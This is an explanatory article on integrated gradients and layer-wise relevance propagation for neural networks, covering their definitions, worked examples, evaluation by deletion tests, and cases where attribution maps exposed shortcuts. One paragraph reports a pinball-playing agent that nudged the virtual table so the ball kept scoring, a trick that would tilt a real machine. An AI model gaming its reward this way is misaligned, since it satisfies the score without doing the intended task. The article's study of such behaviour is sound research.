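# Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation: what they show, where they mislead, and how they compare with explanations written by people

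## What an attribution map claims and how it is judged

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining single predictions of neural networks. Both take a trained network and one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and give each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for its share in the prediction. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, shows these numbers as colours laid over the input, usually red for parts that raised the score and blue for parts that lowered it. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. Researchers had been producing similar maps since about 2010, and the early work left room for disagreement about what the number on a pixel means.

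### From input values to a score

A neural network is a function from a list of numbers to one or more scores. For a photograph, the list holds the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel; for a sentence, it holds a short list of numbers for each word. An image classifier returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. One can explain either the logit or the probability. The choice matters because the probability of "dog" also rises when the logit for "cat" falls. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

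Layers of units lie between the input and the logits. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without such functions, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum, which is a linear model.

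The gradient of a score lists its slope with respect to each input value. If the slope for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, provided the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, so a gradient takes little compute even for an image with a million pixels.

### Sensitivity, share and removal

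A reader could interpret the number on a pixel in three ways. It could measure sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. It could be the pixel's share of the score, in which case the numbers for all the pixels should add up to the score. Or it could measure the effect of removal, meaning how far the score would fall if someone replaced the pixel with an uninformative value, such as zero or grey.

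*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But the first contributes the larger share of C, $105,000 compared with $10,000 (the paper misprints the second figure as $1,000). Removing either investment lowers the prediction by exactly its share. Slope, share and loss on removal are different quantities, but in a linear model slope times value gives the share, which equals the loss on removal.

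This can fail with a single ReLU. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 1. A small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount, while a small change in x₂ has no effect. Yet setting either input to zero takes the output to zero, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the shares that two methods assign. Integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing and averages over every order in which the inputs could enter, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

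Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for five methods, including integrated gradients and a basic form of LRP. The attributions of a group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly, and then all five methods give the same numbers. The min function shows why. Its two attributions would each have to equal 1, and so would their sum, which is impossible because one number per input cannot represent the inputs' joint effect. The methods do sometimes agree in practice, as they did on a very shallow network that classified film reviews.

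### Gradient maps and saturation

The first gradient explanations measured sensitivity. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a decision by the gradient of the class probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. The paper tested this on a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The two others share a label, but their explanations point in opposite directions because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have hidden this difference. The paper also noted that the gradient vanishes wherever the probability is flat, a limit that became important later.

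Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks in 2013. They took the gradient of the class score, dropped the signs, and kept the largest value across the colour channels for each pixel. The resulting maps contain information about where an object is. By adding a segmentation step, they located objects with a 46.4% error in that year's ImageNet challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained on class names without object positions. Because the maps omit the signs, they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

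Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), used deconvolution to project activity inside a network back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches the gradient computation except at the ReLU. A gradient passes back through a ReLU where the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, whereas the deconvolution signal passes where the returning signal is itself positive. Guided backpropagation, a variant from 2014, requires both conditions. Zeiler and Fergus also measured the effect of removal directly, by covering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changed. The result depends on the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues repeated the exercise, only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

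Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of its input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the input went to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, though Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the input image itself. An input whose value is zero always receives an attribution of zero, no matter how much its absence affects the score.

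A network's slope often changes with its input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0 the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so f is 0. As x rises to 1, f also rises to 1. Beyond that, the ReLU receives a negative number and returns 0, so f stays at 1, an effect called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is therefore zero, and so is gradient × input, even though the output is 1 and would drop to 0 if x did. Zero correctly describes the effect of a small change in x, but it is badly wrong as a measure of x's share of the output or of the effect of removing x.

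Saturation also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns together, GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they plot, gradient × input missed GATA altogether, while their method, DeepLIFT, picked out both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Integrated gradients addresses saturation by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline to the input. In a ReLU network, the simplest LRP rule reduces to gradient × input, so it has the same problem.

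### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can be judged by two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this distinction. Researchers often measure plausibility by how much a model's highlights overlap with those drawn by people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right.

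It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A text generator trained on reasons that people wrote can supply sensible reasons for a classifier's answers, with no guarantee that they match what the classifier computed. An explanation can also be faithful but seem implausible, because the network uses evidence that a person would not. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients put attribution on the leaf as well as on the insect. If the network does use the leaf, the map is correct, but someone who expects only the butterfly to be highlighted will still rate it lower. The map will also score lower on any automatic test that measures how much attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object.

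Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that even a measured benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to the classifier's reasoning. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human labels. This matters most when people act on the explanation, as when a judge reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

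### The deletion test

A test of faithfulness should not depend on human judgment. The usual one is the deletion test, which removes the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe a version for colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They then averaged the fall in the score over all the steps. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP maps produced the largest fall, followed by deconvolution and then gradient maps. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than replacing squares in random order.

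All five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper, though the test doesn't use LRP's rules. More importantly, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge, filling squares with noise tests the effect of removal, whereas a gradient map shows sensitivity, so the gradient did worse on a test of something it does not measure. Which method does best can also depend on how much of the image is deleted. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that deleting pixels one at a time in order of their individual removal effects lowered the score faster at first, but the order from integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels.

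Attribution maps for text have two standard scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted class drops when the highest-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only those words remain, and lower is better.

The main weakness of all these tests is that an image with squares of noise, or a sentence with words missing, resembles nothing in the training data. The score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because it has lost evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester "removes" a word by replacing it with the special token MASK. Every deletion then produces the same input, a lone MASK, which never occurred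 in training for the task. The model's output for that input, and therefore every score the tester computes, depends largely on factors such as the model's starting weights.

One remedy is to retrain the network after deletion. Hase and colleagues prefer to include inputs with missing words in the training from the start, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets. Both remedies require training a model again, so neither fixes a deletion test on an ordinary network already in use. Hase and colleagues also found that, for equal computing time, only their own search procedure consistently beat trying random sets of words, and integrated gradients did not.

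Whether faithfulness and plausibility pull against each other in practice is partly an empirical matter. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six attribution methods on text classifiers and used word rankings from GPT-4 as the standard of plausibility. Shapley values and LIME, two methods that work by altering the input many times, did well on both counts. More surprising is how GPT-4's own rankings fared on the deletion test. For one classifier of newsgroup posts, they reached a comprehensiveness of 0.58, against 0.22 for integrated gradients and 0.89 for Shapley values. An outside guess about which words ought to matter thus beat a calculation from the network's own gradients. I would not lean on this too hard, but the direction is

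 the same for the second classifier that Lu and Ma tried. Shapley values have an advantage on a test that removes words, since removing words is how one computes them. And GPT-4 stood in for people on the strength of its agreement with a single researcher, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86.

### The forms a person's explanation takes

People do not naturally explain an answer by giving every word a number. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 data sets of human explanations for language tasks and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. For example, Lu and Ma's data include a line from a film review, "something the true film buff will enjoy", with the label "positive". One person might explain the label by highlighting "enjoy". Highlighted words form a rationale, which one can compare directly with an attribution map after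 deciding how many of the map's top words to count. Another person might write that the reviewer recommends the film to enthusiasts. That reason depends on the meaning of the whole line rather than on any single word, so comparing it with a map requires more interpretation.

A third form is the contrast, which explains why the answer is this one and not another. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras and colleagues, 2020) lists contrastive explanations among the kinds that give insight into predictions. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the score for "9" on an image of a handwritten 3. The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, came out as evidence against a 9, and the gap at the lower left as evidence for it. Neither gap contains ink, so someone asked to highlight the strokes that make the digit a 3 could not mark them, but could easily say that it is not a 9 because the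 loop is open.

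## Layer-wise relevance propagation, 2015: passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a prediction score among the inputs by working backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) designed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to measure each pixel's share of an image classifier's score, rather than how sensitive the score is to small changes in that pixel.

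### Conservation

The quantity that LRP passes back is called relevance. The output starts with relevance equal to the score, usually a logit. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, and each of those adds up what it receives from above. The conservation principle requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (input)

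Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so many ways of splitting the score are allowed. They use a linear classifier to show that a split can satisfy conservation and still make no sense. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution gives the right total, but it also gives every input the same sign as the prediction. An input that lowered a positive score then counts as support for it. A better split gives each input its own signed contribution, plus an equal part of the bias.

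### The basic rule on a small network

Let a_i be the activation of unit i, w_ij the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, and z_ij = a_i·w_ij its contribution to j. Unit j adds up these contributions and its bias b_j to get z_j, then applies its nonlinear function. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of j in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

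A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  y = 2h₂ − h₁

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, and y = 5. The output starts with relevance 5. Hidden unit h₂ contributed 6 of this and h₁ contributed −1, and these become their relevances. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 2 and 1 to h₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to h₁, which sum to 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. In total, x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 3, which add up to the original 5.

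The smaller input gets the larger share because it increases y in two ways. It raises h₂, which counts toward y, and lowers h₁, which counts against y.

When a unit has a bias, LRP-0 conserves relevance only approximately. The bias takes the fraction b_j/z_j of the unit's relevance, and the rest reaches the layer below. One can spread the bias's share over the inputs, as in the linear example.

Gradient × input gives the same answer for this network. Near the input, y equals x₁ + 3x₂, so the slopes are 1 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 3. In general, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) states that LRP-0 equals gradient × input if the network contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values. To see why, suppose the relevance of every unit in a layer equals its activation times the slope of the output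 with respect to it. This is true at the output, where the slope is 1. An active ReLU returns z_j unchanged, so dividing by z_j cancels the activation and leaves the slope. Multiplying by a_i·w_ij and summing over j then gives the activation of i times its slope, and the argument repeats one layer down. An inactive ReLU passes nothing back under either method. The equality also requires that the bias terms are not spread over the inputs.

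LRP-0 and gradient × input give different results for nonlinear functions other than ReLU. For example, suppose a single unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, to an input of 2 with a weight of 1. Its output is 0.96, and LRP-0 assigns all of that to the input. The slope there is only about 0.07, so gradient × input gives 0.14. LRP-0 therefore avoids saturation in a tanh unit but not in a ReLU network. Attention layers need separate rules because they multiply activations together.

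### Rules that divide the relevance differently

LRP-0 can produce large relevances that nearly cancel. If x₂ were 1.99 instead of 1, h₁ would be 0.01 and its relevance would be −0.01. Yet the rule would pass −2 to x₁ and +1.99 to x₂, because the two contributions to h₁ are large and opposite. In an image network with thousands of such units, this speckles the map with red and blue.

The epsilon rule damps this by adding a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

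R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

In the example with x₂ = 1.99, setting ε = 1 shrinks both amounts passed down from h₁ to about 0.02. But ε also absorbs relevance at every layer, and if it is very large, almost none reaches the input.

The gamma rule, a later addition, gives extra weight to positive connections. For non-negative activations, and with w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, it is:

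R_i = Σ_j a_i(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) · R_j

At γ = 0 this is LRP-0 without biases. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less and less.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, so that they cannot cancel in the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, while later papers mostly use the form above. It needs no stabiliser, and the user can choose how much the opposing evidence counts. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part disappears and the z-plus rule remains:

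R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

On the small network, z-plus passes the whole relevance of 5 to h₂, because h₁ contributed negatively. x₁ contributed 2 to h₂ and x₂ contributed 1, so they receive about 3.33 and 1.67, which reverses their ranking. The table gives the results of all the rules for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. In the alpha-beta row, the rule divides h₂'s relevance among the positive contributions alone, because h₂ has no negative ones.

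| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.83 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | −0.45 | 5.45 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −5 | 10 | −3.33 | 8.33 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| LRP-0 at the output, z-plus below | −1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

"LRP" is therefore the name of a family of methods, which can give different answers about which input matters more and even about whether an input helped. All but one of these results satisfy conservation exactly, so conservation can't be used to choose among those. Removing an input doesn't settle the question here either, because setting either one to zero lowers y from 5 to 2. The rules can still be compared by what they leave out. Z-plus leaves out h₁, a unit that counts against y, and so misses that x₂ also helps by holding h₁ down.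 Its result also depends on how the hidden units arrange the calculation, so it lacks the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues later required. Readers need the name of the rule and its settings to interpret the colours in an "LRP map".

People often use different rules at different depths. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and z-plus in the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. The final layer combines evidence for a class with evidence for its rivals, so a rule that drops negative contributions there would lose much of what separates the classes. In the convolutional layers, noise from near-cancelling contributions is the bigger problem, and a rule that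 favours positive contributions gives a smoother map. The gamma rule is a compromise between epsilon and z-plus. The first layer may need yet another rule, since rescaled pixel values can be negative, unlike ReLU outputs. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they concern the map's look and stability at least as much as its faithfulness. The last row of the table shows that mixing rules produces yet another answer.

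### The deep Taylor justification

The rules so far rest on an intuition about fair division. In 2017, several of LRP's inventors published deep Taylor decomposition, an attempt to derive some of these rules from calculus.

Its starting point is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there. If the point is a root x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, the first-order terms divide the whole score among the inputs:

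f(x) ≈ Σ_d (slope of f at x̃ with respect to x_d) · (x_d − x̃_d)

Bach and colleagues considered applying Taylor expansion to a whole network but found it hard to choose the root. The nearest root may look identical to the original image, so the differences x_d − x̃_d would be uninformative. A root on the straight line to an image of another class probably doesn't resemble any natural image. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one unit at a time, because each unit's function is simple enough to have roots in closed form.

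The unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how a root turns into a rule. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 its value is 1, and its slopes are 1 and −1. It reaches zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so there are many roots:

- The root (0, 0) gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, which is the LRP-0 split.
- The root (1, 1), which lowers only the input with the positive weight, gives 1 and 0, which is the z-plus split.
- The nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), gives one half to each. This corresponds to dividing by squared weights.

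According to Sixt and colleagues, deep Taylor decomposition uses the z-plus rule for layers that follow a ReLU and the squared-weight rule for inputs that can take any value. The z-plus root stays within the non-negative values that ReLU units can produce, and it never yields negative relevance. The expansion is exact for all three roots, so the choice between them depends on extra requirements such as these, not on calculus alone.

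The small network also shows that the layer-by-layer step involves an approximation. After z-plus has passed everything to h₂, the next step treats the relevance of h₂ as 5/3 times its activation and holds the factor 5/3 fixed. That relevance is actually y, which equals x₁ + 3x₂ near this input, and the factor changes with the inputs. Expanding the true expression around zero gives 2 and 3, as LRP-0 and gradient × input do, so the z-plus ranking comes from the approximation.

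The hidden roots are also a problem, because the explanation can compare the network's state with one it could never be in. In the output step, z-plus lowers h₂ to 0.5 and leaves h₁ at 1, because that makes y zero. If the inputs are brightnesses and cannot be negative, no input produces this pair, since x₁ + x₂ is never smaller than x₁ − x₂. Sixt and colleagues also object that in deep networks, z-plus maps depend less and less on the later layers. I take the derivation as a description of what z-plus computes rather than as a reason to trust its maps, which need to be tested by experiment.

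### The source tag on the horse photographs

The first experiments of this kind used handwritten digits. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels with the highest relevance, from black to white or the reverse, and very slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank. Inverting the most relevant blank pixels around a 3 made the network classify it as an 8, which confirmed that the network used the gaps as evidence for a 3.

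LRP's best-known discovery concerns a Fisher vector classifier of photographs, not a neural network. This older design summarises how small patches of an image differ from typical patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared it with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They extended LRP to the Fisher vector classifier by passing relevance from the summary to the patches, then spreading it evenly over the pixels in each patch.

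The two systems were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, a standard score for ranked results, was 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. The network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector relevance lay in the bottom left corner of the photograph, where there was a small copyright tag. The Fisher vector map averaged over a sample of horse photographs also showed high relevance in that corner, so the pattern was not limited to one image. Removing the tag from an image changed the Fisher vector map completely but left the network's map largely unchanged.

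These Fisher vector maps used ε = 100, which breaks conservation. The researchers chose this setting anyway because it did best in tests that replaced the most relevant regions with noise.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Lapuschkin formerly published as Bach.) They report that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and the prediction changed to "horse".

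The pasted tag is the strongest evidence here because adding it to a picture with no horse isolates the tag's effect. A map can only highlight a corner, and cutting something out of a photograph might disturb a classifier for other reasons. In the earlier paper's results for boats, the Fisher vector relevance lay mostly on the water below the boat, so Bach and colleagues predicted that the classifier would do badly on boats out of the water. That prediction is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the Ferrari test because it rests only on a map.

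Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse who seemed to understand human language. Hans was actually reading his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Someone had to look at the right map to find the tag, and nobody can inspect thousands of maps with equal care. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the maps automatically, using a procedure they called spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks all the maps for a class to the same size, clusters them by similarity and presents the clearly separate groups to a person. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses into four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

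The procedure also found a fault in the deep network. One group of aeroplane maps had its relevance on the padding, the strips that the researchers had added at the borders to make each image square. Aeroplanes usually appear against plain blue sky, so their padding was plain blue too. Manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed the fault. When the researchers changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the fault in the same way as the edited horse and car photographs.

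A third case from the same paper involved a network that played Atari Pinball at better than human level. After long training, its maps showed relevance on a few high-scoring switches and none on the flippers. The researchers watched the games that produced these maps and saw that the network moved the ball near a switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over the switch and scoring. On a real pinball machine, this nudging would have triggered a tilt. The recorded play confirmed what the network was doing and arguably would have revealed the trick without the maps, but the maps helped the researchers decide where to look.

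### Biases in tissue images

Hägele and colleagues used LRP on networks that recognise cancer in stained tissue from skin, breast and lung. They studied three kinds of bias, all of which they had planted or knew about beforehand. Their experiments therefore test whether a map can reveal a known kind of bias, and are weaker evidence that a pathologist would notice one that nobody suspected.

In the clearest case, they replaced a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer image with a single colour close to that of the stain. Each image measured 200 by 200 pixels, and in some the square was hardly visible. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same flaw. The perfect score might have raised suspicion, but accuracy alone gave no other warning. The relevance maps highlighted the square, and the map of a single affected image was enough to reveal the problem.

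Another bias came from the labels in an existing collection of 2,116 breast tissue images, which described only the cell at the centre of each image. A network trained on these images concentrated its relevance at the centre and sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. As a check, the team trained a second network on random crops, so that the labelled cell was no longer always in the middle. Its relevance was spread more evenly, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates two classes, improved by 5%. This improvement shows that the concentration at the centre was a fault in the network and not just an effect of the explanation method.

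For the third bias, the researchers left dead tissue out of the training images for melanoma. With the resulting network, about half of the dead areas they examined received positive relevance for cancer. A comparison network trained on the full data correctly distinguished dead tissue from cancer. Only five test images contained dead tissue.

They also compared maps from ordinary networks with a pathologist's labels for 8,486 individual cells. The maps agreed with these labels far better than chance. This checks plausibility, since it assumes that a good classifier would use every cancer cell. The disagreements were more informative. In two of the five melanoma images, the map gave small positive relevance to immune cells that had moved into the tumour. A network that learns to associate such cells with cancer could be right for the wrong reason, but this suspicion came from the maps and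 was not tested with edited images.

### Words in newsgroup posts

LRP works the same way on text, except that a word's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers that represent it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied it to two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. One was a convolutional network that started from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. The other was a linear classifier based on word counts. The network's accuracy was 80.19% and the linear classifier's was 80.10%.

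As with the horses, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate but used different evidence. For posts about space, the network's most relevant words were related to the subject, and some of them had never occurred in its training posts. The linear classifier gave high relevance to the names "henry", "pat" and "nicho". The researchers traced this to the training data. Of the 201 occurrences of "henry", 79.1% were in posts about space, and "nicho" appeared in nine posts, all of them about space. In a linear classifier, a word's relevance is its weight times its value, plus a share of the bias, so there is little doubt that the names affected its predictions.

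The network's maps needed a different check because its layers give a propagation rule more chances to go wrong. Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on 4,963 posts of at least 100 words, replacing up to 50 words in each with zeros. Among posts the network had classified correctly, removing words in order of LRP relevance lowered accuracy faster than removing them by squared gradient or at random. The LRP and squared-gradient rankings began with the same word in 81.9% of the posts from three topics, but they had the same top four words in only 4.0%.

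The researchers also tested whether the sign of a word's relevance was meaningful. They took posts that the network had misclassified and removed the words with the most negative relevance for the correct topic, and many of the predictions became correct. Squared gradients are never negative, and removing the words with the smallest squared gradients helped less than removing words at random.

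## Integrated gradients, 2017: adding up gradients between a baseline and the input

LRP starts from a procedure, and its users then choose among several rules for carrying it out. Sundararajan and colleagues instead started from properties that any attribution method should have, which they called axioms, and then looked for a method that satisfies them. They claimed that integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms and that hardly any other method does. The first claim has held up with a small correction, but the second was wrong as stated, and later work has replaced it with narrower results.

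### Averaging the slope on the way from the baseline

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or, for text, word vectors filled with zeros. (The choice of baseline affects the map.) Imagine a photograph fading in from black, with every pixel moving from its baseline value to its final value at a steady rate. At a moment t between 0 and 1, the network receives x′ + t(x − x′). The attribution of input i is the distance it travels multiplied by the average slope along the way:

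IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here F is the score and ∂F/∂x_i is its slope with respect to input i.

In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, averaging the gradients recovers the attribution that gradient × input missed. With a baseline of 0, the slope along the path is 1 until x reaches 1 and zero after that. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output.

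For a real network, nobody can solve the integral exactly, so one replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x_i′) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Each point needs its own backward pass, so a map with 100 steps takes about 100 times as much computation as a gradient map. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

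Completeness provides a way to check this, because the exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two forward passes to compute. If the sum of the computed attributions differs from that figure by more than about 5%, the user should add steps. In the saturation example, 20 steps give 0.9 instead of 1, because the tenth point is exactly at the bend, where software normally treats the slope of a ReLU as zero. With 100 steps the result is 0.98, and with 300 it is 0.993. Taking the slope at the middle of each step rather than at its end gives exactly 1 with 20 steps.

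The check catches only numerical error, and it can miss some of that because errors on individual pixels can cancel in the total. The total can also be right when its division among the pixels makes no sense, as Bach and colleagues showed for conservation with a linear classifier.

On the small network from the LRP section, integrated gradients gives the same attributions as LRP-0 and gradient × input, 2 and 3. Neither ReLU switches on or off along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the slopes stay at 1 and 3. When the baseline is zero, the three methods can disagree on a ReLU network only if it has biases, because without them, multiplying the whole input by a positive number never switches a unit on or off.

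### The axioms

In the table, A_i(x, x′, F) is the attribution that a method gives to input i, and A(F) is short for all the attributions of F at a fixed input and baseline.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If only one input differs from the baseline and the score differs too, that input gets a non-zero attribution. | x_j = x_j′ for all j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′) ⇒ A_i ≠ 0 |
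| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | An input that never affects the score gets zero. | ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere ⇒ A_i = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | F(z) = G(z) for all z ⇒ A(F) = A(G) |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their attributions. | A(αF + βG) = αA(F) + βA(G) |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in the score. | Σ_i A_i = F(x) − F(x′) |
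| Symmetry-preserving | If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | F(z) = F(z with z_i and z_j swapped) for all z, x_i = x_j, x_i′ = x_j′ ⇒ A_i = A_j |

Most of these properties follow quickly for integrated gradients. The formula uses only the slopes of F, which do not depend on how a network arranges its units. The slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, and an input that has no effect on F has slope zero everywhere. Completeness comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each moment along the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each input's slope times its speed, and adding up these changes over the path gives the total change in score.

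Sensitivity(a) follows because an input that stays at its baseline value gets zero attribution, so the one input that changes gets credit for the whole change in the output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness alone doesn't guarantee sensitivity(a). A method that always credits the first pixel with the entire change is complete, but it fails sensitivity(a) when a different pixel is the only one that changed.

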